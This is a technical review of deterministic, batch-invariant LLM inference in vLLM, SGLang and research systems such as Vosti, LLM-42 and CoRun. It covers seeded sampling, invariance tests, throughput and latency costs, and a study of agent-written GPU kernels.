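Over many seeds, this picks each token at the rate given by the model's probabilities. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the first should be picked 73% of the time. If the hash gives 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the noise is −0.19 and 1.03. The totals are then 1.81 and 2.03, so the second token is picked. The same seed and logits always give this result.

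In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the user supplies another. Users who want several different but repeatable answers can send several seeds. vLLM's documentation also shows a seed being set for a request. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p sampling, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens. The answers stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. In their own reinforcement-learning runs, Xin and colleagues refuse requests with any other kind of sampling.

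### Supported models and hardware

Hardware support for batch-invariant kernels has widened quickly since 2025. According to an earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, the feature required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100's generation or newer. The current page still describes the feature as a beta, but lists support for NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 onward, three generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs that can run Triton. A separate edition of the page covers two series of Huawei's Ascend processors. SGLang's deterministic mode also runs on NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend hardware.

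vLLM's developers have tested the mode on a long list of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Phi-4, Gemma 2 and one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Other models may work, but nobody has checked them officially. The tests are not identical for every entry. For one of IBM's Granite models, the developers left out the comparison of decode with prefill, because some of its layers keep keys and values for recent tokens only. SGLang supported only dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers) at first, but its documentation now includes a configuration for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has such layers.

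### Testing for invariance

The simplest test is to send the same prompt many times under different conditions and count the distinct answers. LMSYS ran 50 trials per test on Qwen3-8B, varying the batch size, mixing short and long prompts, and batching prompts that shared the beginning of one long text. Ordinary SGLang produced as many as 18 distinct answers, while its deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

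Most rounding differences never change a token, so counting answers misses them. Xin and colleagues therefore compared the bits of the probabilities for the first 16 output tokens. In 26 tests, they reran a request in the same batch, changed the other requests, moved the request to another row, or changed how much of its prompt came from the prefix cache. On Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary SGLang failed 9 tests. Detent and both deterministic modes passed every applicable test on both this model and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

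Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, used an even stricter test and found failures. They compared all the logits in 784 pairs of runs for each model and configuration. The runs in each pair differed in one of four ways: batch size or order, how the server split the prompt, whether the same tokens were generated in decode or processed in prefill, or whether keys and values were reused or freshly computed. The table shows how many pairs matched to the last bit.

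| Software and attention kernel | Model | Batch (of 296) | Prompt chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, invariant, FlashAttention-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, invariant, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
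| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, invariant, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, invariant, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode, so fixing the split size can't make their results match. The kernels passed LMSYS's tests, but those tests didn't compare prefill with decode.

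Gemma 3 failed for other reasons. Some of its layers use only a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 checks the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to apply this window, and the outcome also changes the tile size, so one long request can alter the results of all the others. In SGLang, CUDA graphs triggered a similar decision because they use wider tables to record where the cached keys are. In vLLM's Triton kernel, Qin and colleagues traced some differences to blocks in which the mask hides every key. Such a block should not affect the result, but it could reset the running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which changed the rounding of later blocks.

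These results are consistent with vLLM's documentation, which includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3 in its list of tested models. But an auditor can't take the mode's name as a guarantee of batch invariance. The hardware matters too. One of vLLM's tests checks that speculative decoding gives the same output as normal decoding in batch-invariant mode. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 reports that this test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's small L4 GPU but passed on other hardware.

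#### Proof instead of testing

No test can cover every possible batch, so Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that it is batch-invariant. The proof has two parts. For each kernel, an analyser compares a run on a batch of any size with a run on a single row from that batch. It matches every operation on that row in the first run with an operation in the second, and checks that both operations use the same inputs in the same order.

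For the rest of the program, the proof shows by induction that every stored key and value equals what a fresh computation would give, because each step preserves this equality whatever the server shares, deletes or recomputes. Each token's logits therefore depend only on the text before it.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models from the Llama and Gemma families, including Gemma 3 4B. Its proof takes 64,952 lines for about 14,000 lines of program code, and the result still relies on the compiler and the GPU working as expected. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that returned zeros to every request would be deterministic too.

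#### Kernels written by AI

AI agents now write many GPU kernels, and the agents' developers usually judge the kernels by speed and by whether the output is close enough to a reference. Neither criterion shows whether a kernel is batch-invariant. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, October 2026) examined 131 published agent-written kernels. Batch invariance was relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those (23%) gave different bits for the same input in different batches. Among attention kernels, at least half did.

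In one of the attention kernels, the number of splits depends on the batch, which can change a request's result. For long texts, the kernel targets 528 thread blocks, four for each SM of an H100, and divides this target by eight times the batch size to get the number of splits. A batch of 8 leads to 9 splits and a batch of 16 to 5. The calculation also uses the average text length in the batch, so a request's result can change even when the batch size doesn't.

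Bao and colleagues built BIEvolve, a tool that checks each kernel while an agent is working on it. It first reads the source code and rejects any kernel in which a protected quantity, such as the number of splits, depends on the batch. It then runs the kernel on one input alone and again in larger batches, and compares the output bits. It returns rejected kernels to the agent with an explanation. In trials with three agent systems, the share of correct kernels without a known violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept about 92% of their speed advantage over the reference code.

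They also tried each check alone on 200 kernels, half of which had confirmed violations. Reading the code caught 83% of the violations, running the kernels caught 55%, and the two together caught 92% while wrongly rejecting 2% of the other kernels. The running test is quick because it tries only a few batch sizes and always puts the input in the first position, so a kernel can pass it and still give different bits at a batch size it didn't try.

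## How much throughput do batch-invariant kernels cost?

Batch-invariant kernels can't change the order in which they add numbers to suit the batch size, so they usually run more slowly than ordinary ones. Published estimates of the throughput lost by whole systems range from less than 2% to 74%. The figures aren't directly comparable as published, because some measure added running time, some lost throughput and some latency (the time a user waits).

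### Added time and lost throughput

Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU and requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. With batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds at first, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. If a job takes $t_0$ seconds with ordinary kernels and $t_1$ with batch-invariant ones, the throughput loss is

$$1 - \frac{t_0}{t_1} = 1 - \frac{26}{42} = 38\%.$$

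The added time for the same job is 42/26 − 1, or 62%. The gap between added time and throughput loss widens as the slowdown grows. A job that takes ten times as long has 900% added time and a 90% throughput loss.

In the same month, LMSYS reported an average "slowdown" of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. This figure is the mean of six increases in running time, which ranged from 24.4% to 46.0%. LMSYS compares it with 61.5% for Thinking Machines, where running time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. SGLang's six increases are equivalent to throughput losses of 20% to 32%, with an average of 25%.

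### Single kernels

Estimates for matrix multiplication alone differ even more than those for whole systems. The table shows the main measurements of single kernels.

| Kernel | Compared with | Relative time | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in Triton | cuBLAS | About 1.25 | About 20% | Thinking Machines |
| The same Triton kernels, one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | cuBLAS | 2.7 | 63% | Gond and colleagues |
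| Matrix multiplication, worst shape tested | Standard kernel | 36.2 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Matrix multiplication in EigenAI | cuBLAS | 1.02–1.05 | 2–5% | Alves and colleagues |
| RMSNorm in Triton | SGLang's standard kernel | Up to 1.5 | Up to 33% | Gond and colleagues |
| RMSNorm in Python | SGLang's standard kernel | Up to 7 | Up to 86% | Gond and colleagues |
| RMSNorm, averages and softmax | Standard kernels | 2.12–5.61 | 53–82% | Zhao and colleagues |

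The first two rows of the table describe the same published kernels, but the throughput losses are 20% and 63%. Thinking Machines' 20% is a rough overall figure, and the loss was much larger for very small batches, where the kernel's instruction is too big for the input and many SMs have no work. A fixed tile size also wastes work when the batch doesn't fill its tiles, whereas an ordinary library can switch to smaller ones. With 128-row tiles, a batch of 129 rows needs two rows of tiles, as many as a batch of 256, so almost half the work is padding.

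In Gond and colleagues' comparison, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the Triton kernel at 194 trillion. Kernels normally reach their peak on large batches, which have enough tiles to occupy every SM without split-K, so the ban on splitting probably explains little of this gap. On recent GPUs, cuBLAS uses special hardware to move data into an SM and has some threads fetch data while others compute. The Triton kernel lacks both techniques, though neither requires the order of addition to depend on the batch.

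The factor of 36.2 may instead be due to idle SMs. Zhao and colleagues found that the penalty grows with the length of the sums and shrinks as the output gets wider, as one would expect if that were the cause. For example, if a small batch produces an output 1,024 columns wide, split into eight tiles of 128 columns, a kernel without split-K uses only eight SMs. An ordinary kernel that cuts each sum into 16 parts can use 128 SMs and might finish nearly 16 times as fast.

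EigenAI's losses are small partly because it builds on llama.cpp, whose multiplication kernels for compressed weights already add in a fixed order without atomics, so the software needed little change. Alves and colleagues list batch-invariant reductions among the system's safeguards, but their reported tests repeat prompts on the same or different machines and don't vary the batch. Their figures are therefore better evidence about run-to-run determinism than about batch invariance.

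### Whole systems

A server also spends time on work that batch invariance doesn't affect, so a whole system usually slows down less than its worst-affected kernel. The largest set of small-batch timings is in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), which ran questions from eight standard benchmarks through vLLM in groups of four. The next table puts these results and the other whole-system measurements on the same scale.

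| Source and date | Model | GPU | Software | Workload | Baseline | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | One, not named | vLLM with the first kernels | 1,000 answers of 90–110 tokens | Ordinary vLLM | 53% |
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | One, not named | vLLM with better attention kernel | 1,000 answers of 90–110 tokens | Ordinary vLLM | 38% |
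| LMSYS, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | H200 | SGLang, about version 0.5.3 | 256 requests, 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out | Ordinary SGLang, same attention library | 20–36% |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 PCIe | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | 4,096 requests, all waiting at the start | Ordinary SGLang | 24–36% |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 PCIe | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | Decode with 11 requests | Ordinary SGLang | 56% |
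| Alves and colleagues, January 2026 | Not named | Hopper | EigenAI | Complete model run | Ordinary kernels | 1.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Not named | vLLM 0.25.0 | 300 requests per workload | Ordinary vLLM | Up to 74% |
| Qi and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3-8B and 14B | A6000, A100 or H100 | vLLM | 4 requests, 64 tokens out each | Ordinary vLLM | 54–60% |
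| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 development version | Chats, all waiting at the start | Ordinary SGLang | 17% |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 development version | Scientific papers, all waiting at the start | Ordinary SGLang | 14% |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 development version | Answers for reinforcement learning | Ordinary SGLang | 20% |
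| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Four H100s | SGLang, 2026 development version | Answers for reinforcement learning | Ordinary SGLang | 34% |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | Four H100s | SGLang, 2026 development version | Answers for reinforcement learning | Ordinary SGLang | 35% |

The last five rows combine two published ratios, because Xin and colleagues compare SGLang's deterministic mode with their own system, Detent, rather than with ordinary SGLang. On the chats, for example, Detent had 0.964 times the throughput of ordinary SGLang and 1.16 times that of the deterministic mode, so the deterministic mode had 0.964/1.16 = 0.83 times the throughput of ordinary SGLang.

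DeepSeek is missing from the table because it gives no end-to-end figure for the overhead that it calls minimal.

SGLang's deterministic mode loses between a seventh and about a third of throughput in most tests, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode loses more than half in both 2026 studies that compare it with ordinary vLLM. Qin and colleagues found the same ranking in newer versions, vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, on an H200. Their system, Vosti, decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant configurations but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones.

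In software that runs a whole batch on the same kernels, one user who wants a repeatable answer slows down everyone in the batch. In Gond and colleagues' decode test, SGLang generated 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

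### Where the time goes

Zhao and colleagues timed one decode step for 32 requests of different lengths. It took 19.4 milliseconds with vLLM's ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, a throughput loss of 78%. They also broke down a decode step of Qwen3-235B-A22B by operation:

| Operation, summed over all layers | Time added by batch invariance |
|---|---|
| Four groups of matrix multiplications | 8.61 to 19.16 ms each |
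| Attention | 13.97 ms |
| Final multiplication that produces the logits | 0.87 ms |
| RMSNorm | 0.20 ms |

Together, the four groups of multiplications must add at least 45 milliseconds, more than three times as much as attention adds. RMSNorm's batch-invariant kernel takes several times as long as the standard one, but it adds almost no time because RMSNorm is such a small part of the step. Matrix multiplication is therefore the best place to start when speeding up vLLM's mode.

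The final matrix multiplication adds little to the slowdown, although it is large. Its output has a column for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so even a single request produces hundreds of tiles, enough to keep the SMs busy without split-K.

Batch-invariant mode slows decode more than prefill in vLLM. In a test based on real traffic to a commercial service, Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary vLLM finished reading all the prompts after 20 seconds and generating all the answers after 37. In batch-invariant mode, it finished reading the prompts after about 40 seconds and generating the answers after about 124. A likely reason, given by Qin and colleagues, is that vLLM's batch-invariant matrix multiplication uses large tiles, which suit the thousands of rows in a prefill but are mostly padding when a decode step has only a few.

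Qi and colleagues' timings fit this explanation. For Qwen3-8B, the added time was between 1.15 and 1.20 seconds on all eight benchmarks, while ordinary vLLM's running time varied from 0.80 to 0.93 seconds. Every test generated 64 tokens per request, so the added time seems to depend on the number of decode steps, at about 18 milliseconds each, and hardly at all on the prompts. The percentage loss was therefore largest on the benchmarks that ordinary vLLM finished fastest.

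### Why similar tests give different losses

The throughput loss can depend on the baseline, even when two deterministic versions run at nearly the same speed. LMSYS timed 256 requests with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, using two attention libraries. In deterministic mode, FlashInfer took 43.99 seconds and FlashAttention-3 took 44.14. In ordinary mode, they took 30.85 and 34.70 seconds, so the losses were 30% and 21%. An operator would normally choose the fastest library for each mode, and on that basis the loss was 26% to 32% across the three lengths LMSYS tested.

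Other software features can affect throughput more than the kernels do. LMSYS found that running without CUDA graphs on an H100 cut throughput by 64%, from 1,248 to 448 tokens per second, with no change in the order of addition. A test that ran batch-invariant kernels in software that can't use CUDA graphs would therefore greatly exaggerate the slowdown they cause if the baseline did use CUDA graphs.

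Batch-invariant attention is slow on long texts when few requests are active, because its simplest form doesn't split the keys among SMs. Xin and colleagues tested this on eight combinations of model, software and GPU count. With attention splits switched off, Detent's latency was 0.99 to 1.14 times that of the ordinary software on chats, and 1.14 to 1.65 times on documents of about 8,000 tokens sent one or eight at a time. Tuning, which allowed fixed-size splits, reduced the document range to 1.01 to 1.13. When Zhao and colleagues switched off split-KV in decode, they lost 15% to 41% of throughput on prompts of varying length and 1% to 9% on prompts of similar length.

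Larger models don't necessarily lose more throughput. Qi and colleagues measured a slightly smaller loss for the 14-billion-parameter model (54–57%) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (56–60%). Wider layers have more tiles, which leaves fewer SMs idle. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the two larger models lost much more than the small one, but they also ran on four GPUs. With multiple GPUs, SGLang's deterministic mode has to use a slower method for adding numbers across them, so the number of GPUs may explain the difference better than model size.

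### Latency on a busy server

Response times on a busy server can increase by a much larger percentage than throughput falls. Gond and colleagues sent chat requests to SGLang at a fixed rate and measured each one's total response time. At 12 requests per second, the deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 per second, the median rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 71.1 seconds instead of 17.4.

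The reason is that requests wait for one another. In the simplest model of a queue, a server that can complete $\mu$ requests per second and receives $\lambda$ has an average response time of

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

Suppose an ordinary server can complete 20 requests per second and a deterministic one 15, a throughput loss of 25%. If six requests arrive per second, switching to the deterministic server raises the average response time by about half, from 0.07 to 0.11 seconds. If 14 arrive per second, the average becomes six times as long, rising from 0.17 to 1 second. At 16 per second, the deterministic server's queue grows without limit. These times come from a simple queueing formula that assumes requests are processed one at a time. Real servers process them in batches, so the times are only a rough guide, but real servers also slow down sharply as they approach capacity.

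Xin and colleagues measured latency per output token at several loads, up to the maximum that the ordinary software could handle. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as ordinary SGLang, and vLLM 0.26.0's batch-invariant mode took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long as ordinary vLLM. The highest values come from runs in which the queue kept growing, so a longer test would have produced higher ones. For a single decode step, which involves no queue, SGLang's mode took 1.36 to 2.00 times as long on five multi-GPU set-ups, a throughput loss of 26% to 50%.

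If throughput falls by a fraction $L$, an operator needs $1/(1-L)$ times as many GPUs to restore it. A loss of 17% requires 1.2 times as many GPUs, and a loss of 74% requires 3.8 times as many.

### Is the loss inherent or a matter of unfinished code?

Gond and colleagues argue that batch invariance is inherently a poor fit for GPUs because it forbids the adjustments that make kernels fast at different batch sizes. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that no single way of dividing a sum suits both small and large batches. But Thinking Machines and LMSYS attributed most of their throughput losses to kernels that were not yet optimised. LMSYS hoped to reduce SGLang's added time to less than 20%, and ideally to zero.

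Repeating an old test with newer software helps separate these explanations. Gond and colleagues found in January 2026 that SGLang's deterministic mode lost 36% of throughput on the chat workload with Llama 3.1 8B. Xin and colleagues repeated the setting in November with a newer version of SGLang, and the loss was 17%, as calculated above. Latency improved even more. At 12 to 18 requests per second, the deterministic mode increased the median by 116% to 273% in the first study and by 39% to 49% in the second. The two studies used different versions of the H100, but Xin and colleagues also found that the deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast in the newer software as in the version Gond and colleagues used. The newer losses are equivalent to 20% more time on chats and 17% more on scientific papers, so SGLang has roughly reached LMSYS's first goal for this model.

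The evidence on matrix multiplication also favours the second explanation. Xin and colleagues replaced only the ordinary software's kernels for matrix multiplication and for sums across GPUs with batch-invariant ones. GPU time per output token rose by 0.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. Matrix multiplication was the largest source of delay in Zhao and colleagues' breakdown, but vLLM's batch-invariant mode uses Triton kernels for most matrix multiplication, while Xin and colleagues used DeepSeek's DeepGEMM. With a good library, then, the operation that causes most of vLLM's slowdown can be batch-invariant and almost as fast.

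Vosti is further evidence that vLLM's mode has room to improve. Like vLLM's, its matrix multiplication is written in Triton and uses one fixed configuration per layer, yet Vosti decodes faster. Qin and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to smaller tiles, since Vosti's attention is no faster than vLLM's. The drawback of smaller tiles is slower prefill than in either production system.

A fixed order also leaves more freedom than Zhao and colleagues suggest. As the batch changes, a server can switch between kernels that give the same bits, such as DeepSeek's two decode kernels.

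Even the fastest systems lose some throughput. Compared with ordinary SGLang, Detent lost 4% to 5% with Llama 3.1 8B when all requests were waiting at the start. When generating answers for reinforcement learning, it lost 8% with the same model, 13% with Llama 3.1 70B and 16% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Part of this loss is ordinary overhead, such as three extra microseconds for each call of its attention kernel. Another part comes from the restriction itself, because the same settings must serve both long prefills and small decode batches.

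The restriction slows the server more when traffic changes, because Detent's settings must stay fixed while the server runs. When Xin and colleagues used settings tuned for chats on a workload of long documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 4.17 times as long per output token as with the right settings. The median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. The same mismatch added only 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, so the slowdown depends heavily on the model.

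These results suggest that a fixed order of addition inherently reduces throughput by perhaps 5% to 15% when the settings suit the traffic, and that most of the larger losses come from software that could be faster. But Gond and colleagues also object that someone has to write and tune that software for each new model and GPU. Results from NVIDIA's newer B200 support this objection. With Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang's deterministic mode took about 1.6 times as long as the ordinary mode on chats and 2.6 times as long on long documents. Detent, with settings tuned for the B200, took 1.07 and 1.09 times as long.

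## Can a server give repeatable answers without batch-invariant kernels?

A server can get repeatable answers from ordinary kernels by keeping the batch size fixed, since these kernels may change the order of addition when the batch size changes. For example, the four-number kernel described by Zhao and colleagues can give a row different bits alone than in a batch of four. If the server adds three dummy rows whenever the row would be alone, the result is the same in both cases. This requires changing only the server's scheduling, not the kernel.

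The row's position in the batch may change each time, so this works only with position-invariant kernels. The table combines the operations that Gond et al. and Zhao et al. classify. An all-reduce sums data held on several GPUs and gives every GPU the total.

| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (cuBLAS) | No | Yes |
| RMSNorm, averages, softmax (standard kernels) | No | Yes |
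| FlashAttention without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention with split-KV | No | No |
| All-reduce in a ring | No | No |
| All-reduce in a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |
| All-reduce with NVIDIA's multimem instructions | Yes | Yes |

The entry for matrix multiplication matters most, because that operation causes most of the slowdown in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Only two operations in the table, split-KV and ring all-reduce, lack both properties. Split-KV may divide a request's keys differently depending on the lengths of the other texts in the batch, so the server has to turn it off. In a ring all-reduce, the GPUs pass pieces of the data around a circle, and each piece starts at a different GPU, so the order of addition depends on a number's position in the batch. A fixed tree avoids this but makes communication slower.

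### LLM-42: generate first, check afterwards

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang in January 2026, generates tokens in ordinary batches of changing size. It then checks recent tokens by running them through the same model again, all at once, as in prefill. This second pass always processes the same number of tokens, so its results don't depend on how busy the server is. Users see only tokens that have passed the check.

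Suppose the window is four tokens long. The server processes each prompt separately, so the first answer token, A, is the same in every run. Ordinary decoding then proposes B, C and D. The checking pass takes A, B, C and D as input and computes which token should follow each.

- If the results are B, C, D and E, all three proposals were right. The server accepts them and also E, because the checking pass computed E from checked text.
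- If the results begin with B and X, the second proposal was wrong. The server accepts B and X, discards C and D, and resumes decoding after X. It also ignores the last two results, which depend on the rejected token C.

Each pass produces at least one new accepted token, so the server always makes progress. If an answer ends partway through a window, dummy tokens fill the rest.

Even when every token matches, LLM-42 overwrites the keys and values stored during ordinary decoding with those from the checking pass, so that the next window starts from the same bits in every run. Rounding usually changes the stored keys and values without changing the token, so if the server kept the original ones, later windows would start from numbers that depended on the batch. A rejected token shifts where the next window begins, so the same token may be first in its window in one run and third in another.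 Position invariance ensures that the token still gets the same result.

The method resembles speculative decoding, where a small model usually proposes only 2 to 8 tokens at a time because it is often wrong. LLM-42 can check 32 to 64 tokens at once because its proposals come from the full model and differ from the verified output only because of rounding.

#### Choosing the window

Short windows make checking inefficient, because the GPU must read all the model's weights for each pass, however few tokens it checks. On an H100, Gond and colleagues measured up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with short windows and 0.05 with a window of 512. But long windows waste more work, since a mismatch discards every later token in the window. If each proposal has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the expected share discarded from $w$ proposals is

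$$1 - \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=1}^{w}(1-p)^k,$$

because the server keeps proposal $k$ only if the first $k$ are all correct. For small $wp$ this is about $wp/2$. With $p$ = 0.43%, the formula gives 7% for a window of 32 and 40% for 256. The measured recomputation was 6.81% and 46.41%.

Grouped checking avoids most of this tradeoff. The server checks 32 tokens from each of eight requests in a single pass, rather than 256 tokens from one request, so a mismatch discards at most one request's 32-token window. In a test where 12 requests arrived per second and all of them needed determinism, the slowest 1% took at least 56 seconds when the server checked one request at a time, even with the best window size. Checking groups with 256 tokens in total reduced this to 34–35 seconds, still longer than the 28 seconds SGLang's deterministic mode took at the same load.

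#### Determinism for selected requests

LLM-42's main attraction is that users can ask for determinism on individual requests, and the server skips the check for the rest. In the decode test where one deterministic request cut SGLang's throughput by 56%, it cut LLM-42's by only about 2%.

Gond and colleagues also timed eight workloads of 4,096 requests, with all requests queued at the start. On chats, with 10% of requests deterministic, LLM-42 had 1.33 times the throughput of SGLang's deterministic mode and about 15% less than ordinary SGLang. On scientific papers, its throughput stayed within 8% of ordinary SGLang's with up to half of the requests deterministic. When every request was deterministic, LLM-42 had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and was 6% slower on the eighth, chats. Recomputed tokens made up 10.97% of the total on scientific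 papers and at most 2.41% on the other workloads.

Two weaknesses slow the prototype. A checking pass pauses every request on the server, including the ordinary ones, and the server reads prompts one at a time, which is inefficient when they are short.

LLM-42 also can't share a prefix cache between requests or between turns of a conversation. The checking pass computes an answer's keys and values, and a fresh prefill of the same text may round them differently. If turns shared a cache, the next reply could depend on whether the earlier turn was still in it.

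### CoRun: fix the shape in advance

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built on vLLM in August 2026, fixes the shape of the work before computing, so it doesn't need to check or discard any results afterward.

Prompts vary too much in length to pad them all to one size, so CoRun processes each prompt alone, at its natural length. Other requests can't affect the shape, so attention can even use split-KV in this phase. The server admits a request only if the KV cache has room for the longest answer it may generate, so the server never has to delete keys and values and recompute them.

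Decode is easier to standardise because each active request contributes one token per step. CoRun always runs decode with the same number of rows, 256 in the tests, and fills unused rows with padding. This needs little new code because vLLM already records CUDA graphs for several batch sizes and pads each batch to the next recorded size. CoRun has it record only one size. CoRun also turns off split-KV in decode and sums across GPUs in a fixed tree.

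For random sampling, CoRun stores the random number generator's state with each request rather than with its row. A request then gets the same random numbers even if it moves to another row when other requests in the batch finish.

#### Why the answers must match

The proof is by induction over the tokens of the answer. Take two runs, A and B, with the same prompt and seed but different neighbours, rows and arrival times. Let $z_t$ be everything the server holds for the request before step $t$: the text so far, the keys and values, and the sampling settings. We show that $z_t^A = z_t^B$ at every step.

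It holds at the start because both runs read the prompt alone, so every kernel gets the same numbers in the same shape. Now suppose it holds at step $t$. Both runs pad the decode batch to $N$ rows, with the request in row $p_A$ of batch $X^A$ and row $p_B$ of batch $X^B$. Let $D_N(X)_p$ be the model's output for row $p$. Moving the request to the same row in both batches doesn't change its output, because the kernels are position-invariant. Replacing the other rows doesn't change it either, because each row's result depends only on that row's own data. So

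$$D_N(X^A)_{p_A} = D_N(X^B)_{p_B}.$$

The two runs therefore compute the same logits and the same new keys and values. They also use the same random number, which depends only on the seed and the step, so they pick the same token. Hence $z_{t+1}^A = z_{t+1}^B$.

The proof depends on assumptions about the kernels, and the evidence for those assumptions comes from tests. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, both alone and in a batch of 32, and every token and its log probability matched exactly. The answers were at most eight tokens long, so a change of token was unlikely anyway, but comparing exact log probabilities makes the test much more sensitive. The proof also assumes that both runs process the whole prompt from scratch, because reusing part of it from a cache would change the shape of the prefill.

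Both systems therefore guarantee less than Qin and colleagues' proposed definition of deterministic inference, which also requires the logits to stay the same when a server reuses, deletes or recomputes cached keys and values. In reinforcement learning, repeatability alone wouldn't make either system's results match those of the trainer, which processes each finished answer in one pass.

#### What each constraint costs

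CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode across three large models and six workloads. A decode step for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels.

Part of this gain comes from the weak baseline. A CoRun step takes 1.68 times as long as an ordinary one, within the range Xin and colleagues measured for SGLang's deterministic mode on other models and hardware. Zhao and colleagues did not compare CoRun with that mode, so CoRun's advantage over the best batch-invariant software may be much smaller.

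Most of CoRun's remaining gap to ordinary vLLM comes from reading prompts one at a time, with a smaller part from turning off split-KV in decode. In the test based on real traffic, 256 requests arrived at once, and CoRun did no decoding for the first 30 seconds while it read the prompts. After that, its decode throughput reached 83% of ordinary vLLM's peak. The loss from prefilling prompts separately is smaller when prompts are long, because ordinary software can't combine many long prompts in one step anyway. It is also smaller when answers are long, because prefill then takes a smaller share of the time.

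Separating prefill from decode can even improve speed. CoRun was faster than ordinary vLLM when running DeepSeek-V3 with 4,096 input tokens and 128 output tokens. The attention software for that model can't use CUDA graphs when a batch mixes the two phases, and CoRun never mixes them.

Padding wastes more computation when fewer rows hold real requests. Zhao and colleagues tested the extreme case of one active request with different numbers of rows. Throughput fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows, and above 64 rows CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The same problem appeared at the end of the real-traffic test, when one long answer was still running and the other 255 rows were padding. CoRun's gains were smallest on this workload. An operator must choose the number of rows before starting the server, so CoRun suits large jobs with many requests waiting better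 than a public service whose traffic rises and falls.

### Why the two papers disagree about LLM-42

Zhao and colleagues also tested LLM-42 and got much worse results than its developers. When every request needed determinism, it was slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. They measured the rollback ratio, the share of proposed tokens that the check rejects, with a 64-token window on chats:

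| Model | Rollback ratio | Implied rate of wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.94% | about 1 in 160 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.25% | about 1 in 110 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.41% | about 1 in 50 |

The last column comes from applying the formula for discarded proposals in reverse. The high ratio for Qwen3-30B-A3B may be due to its mixture-of-experts layers. A rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result by far more than the last digit.

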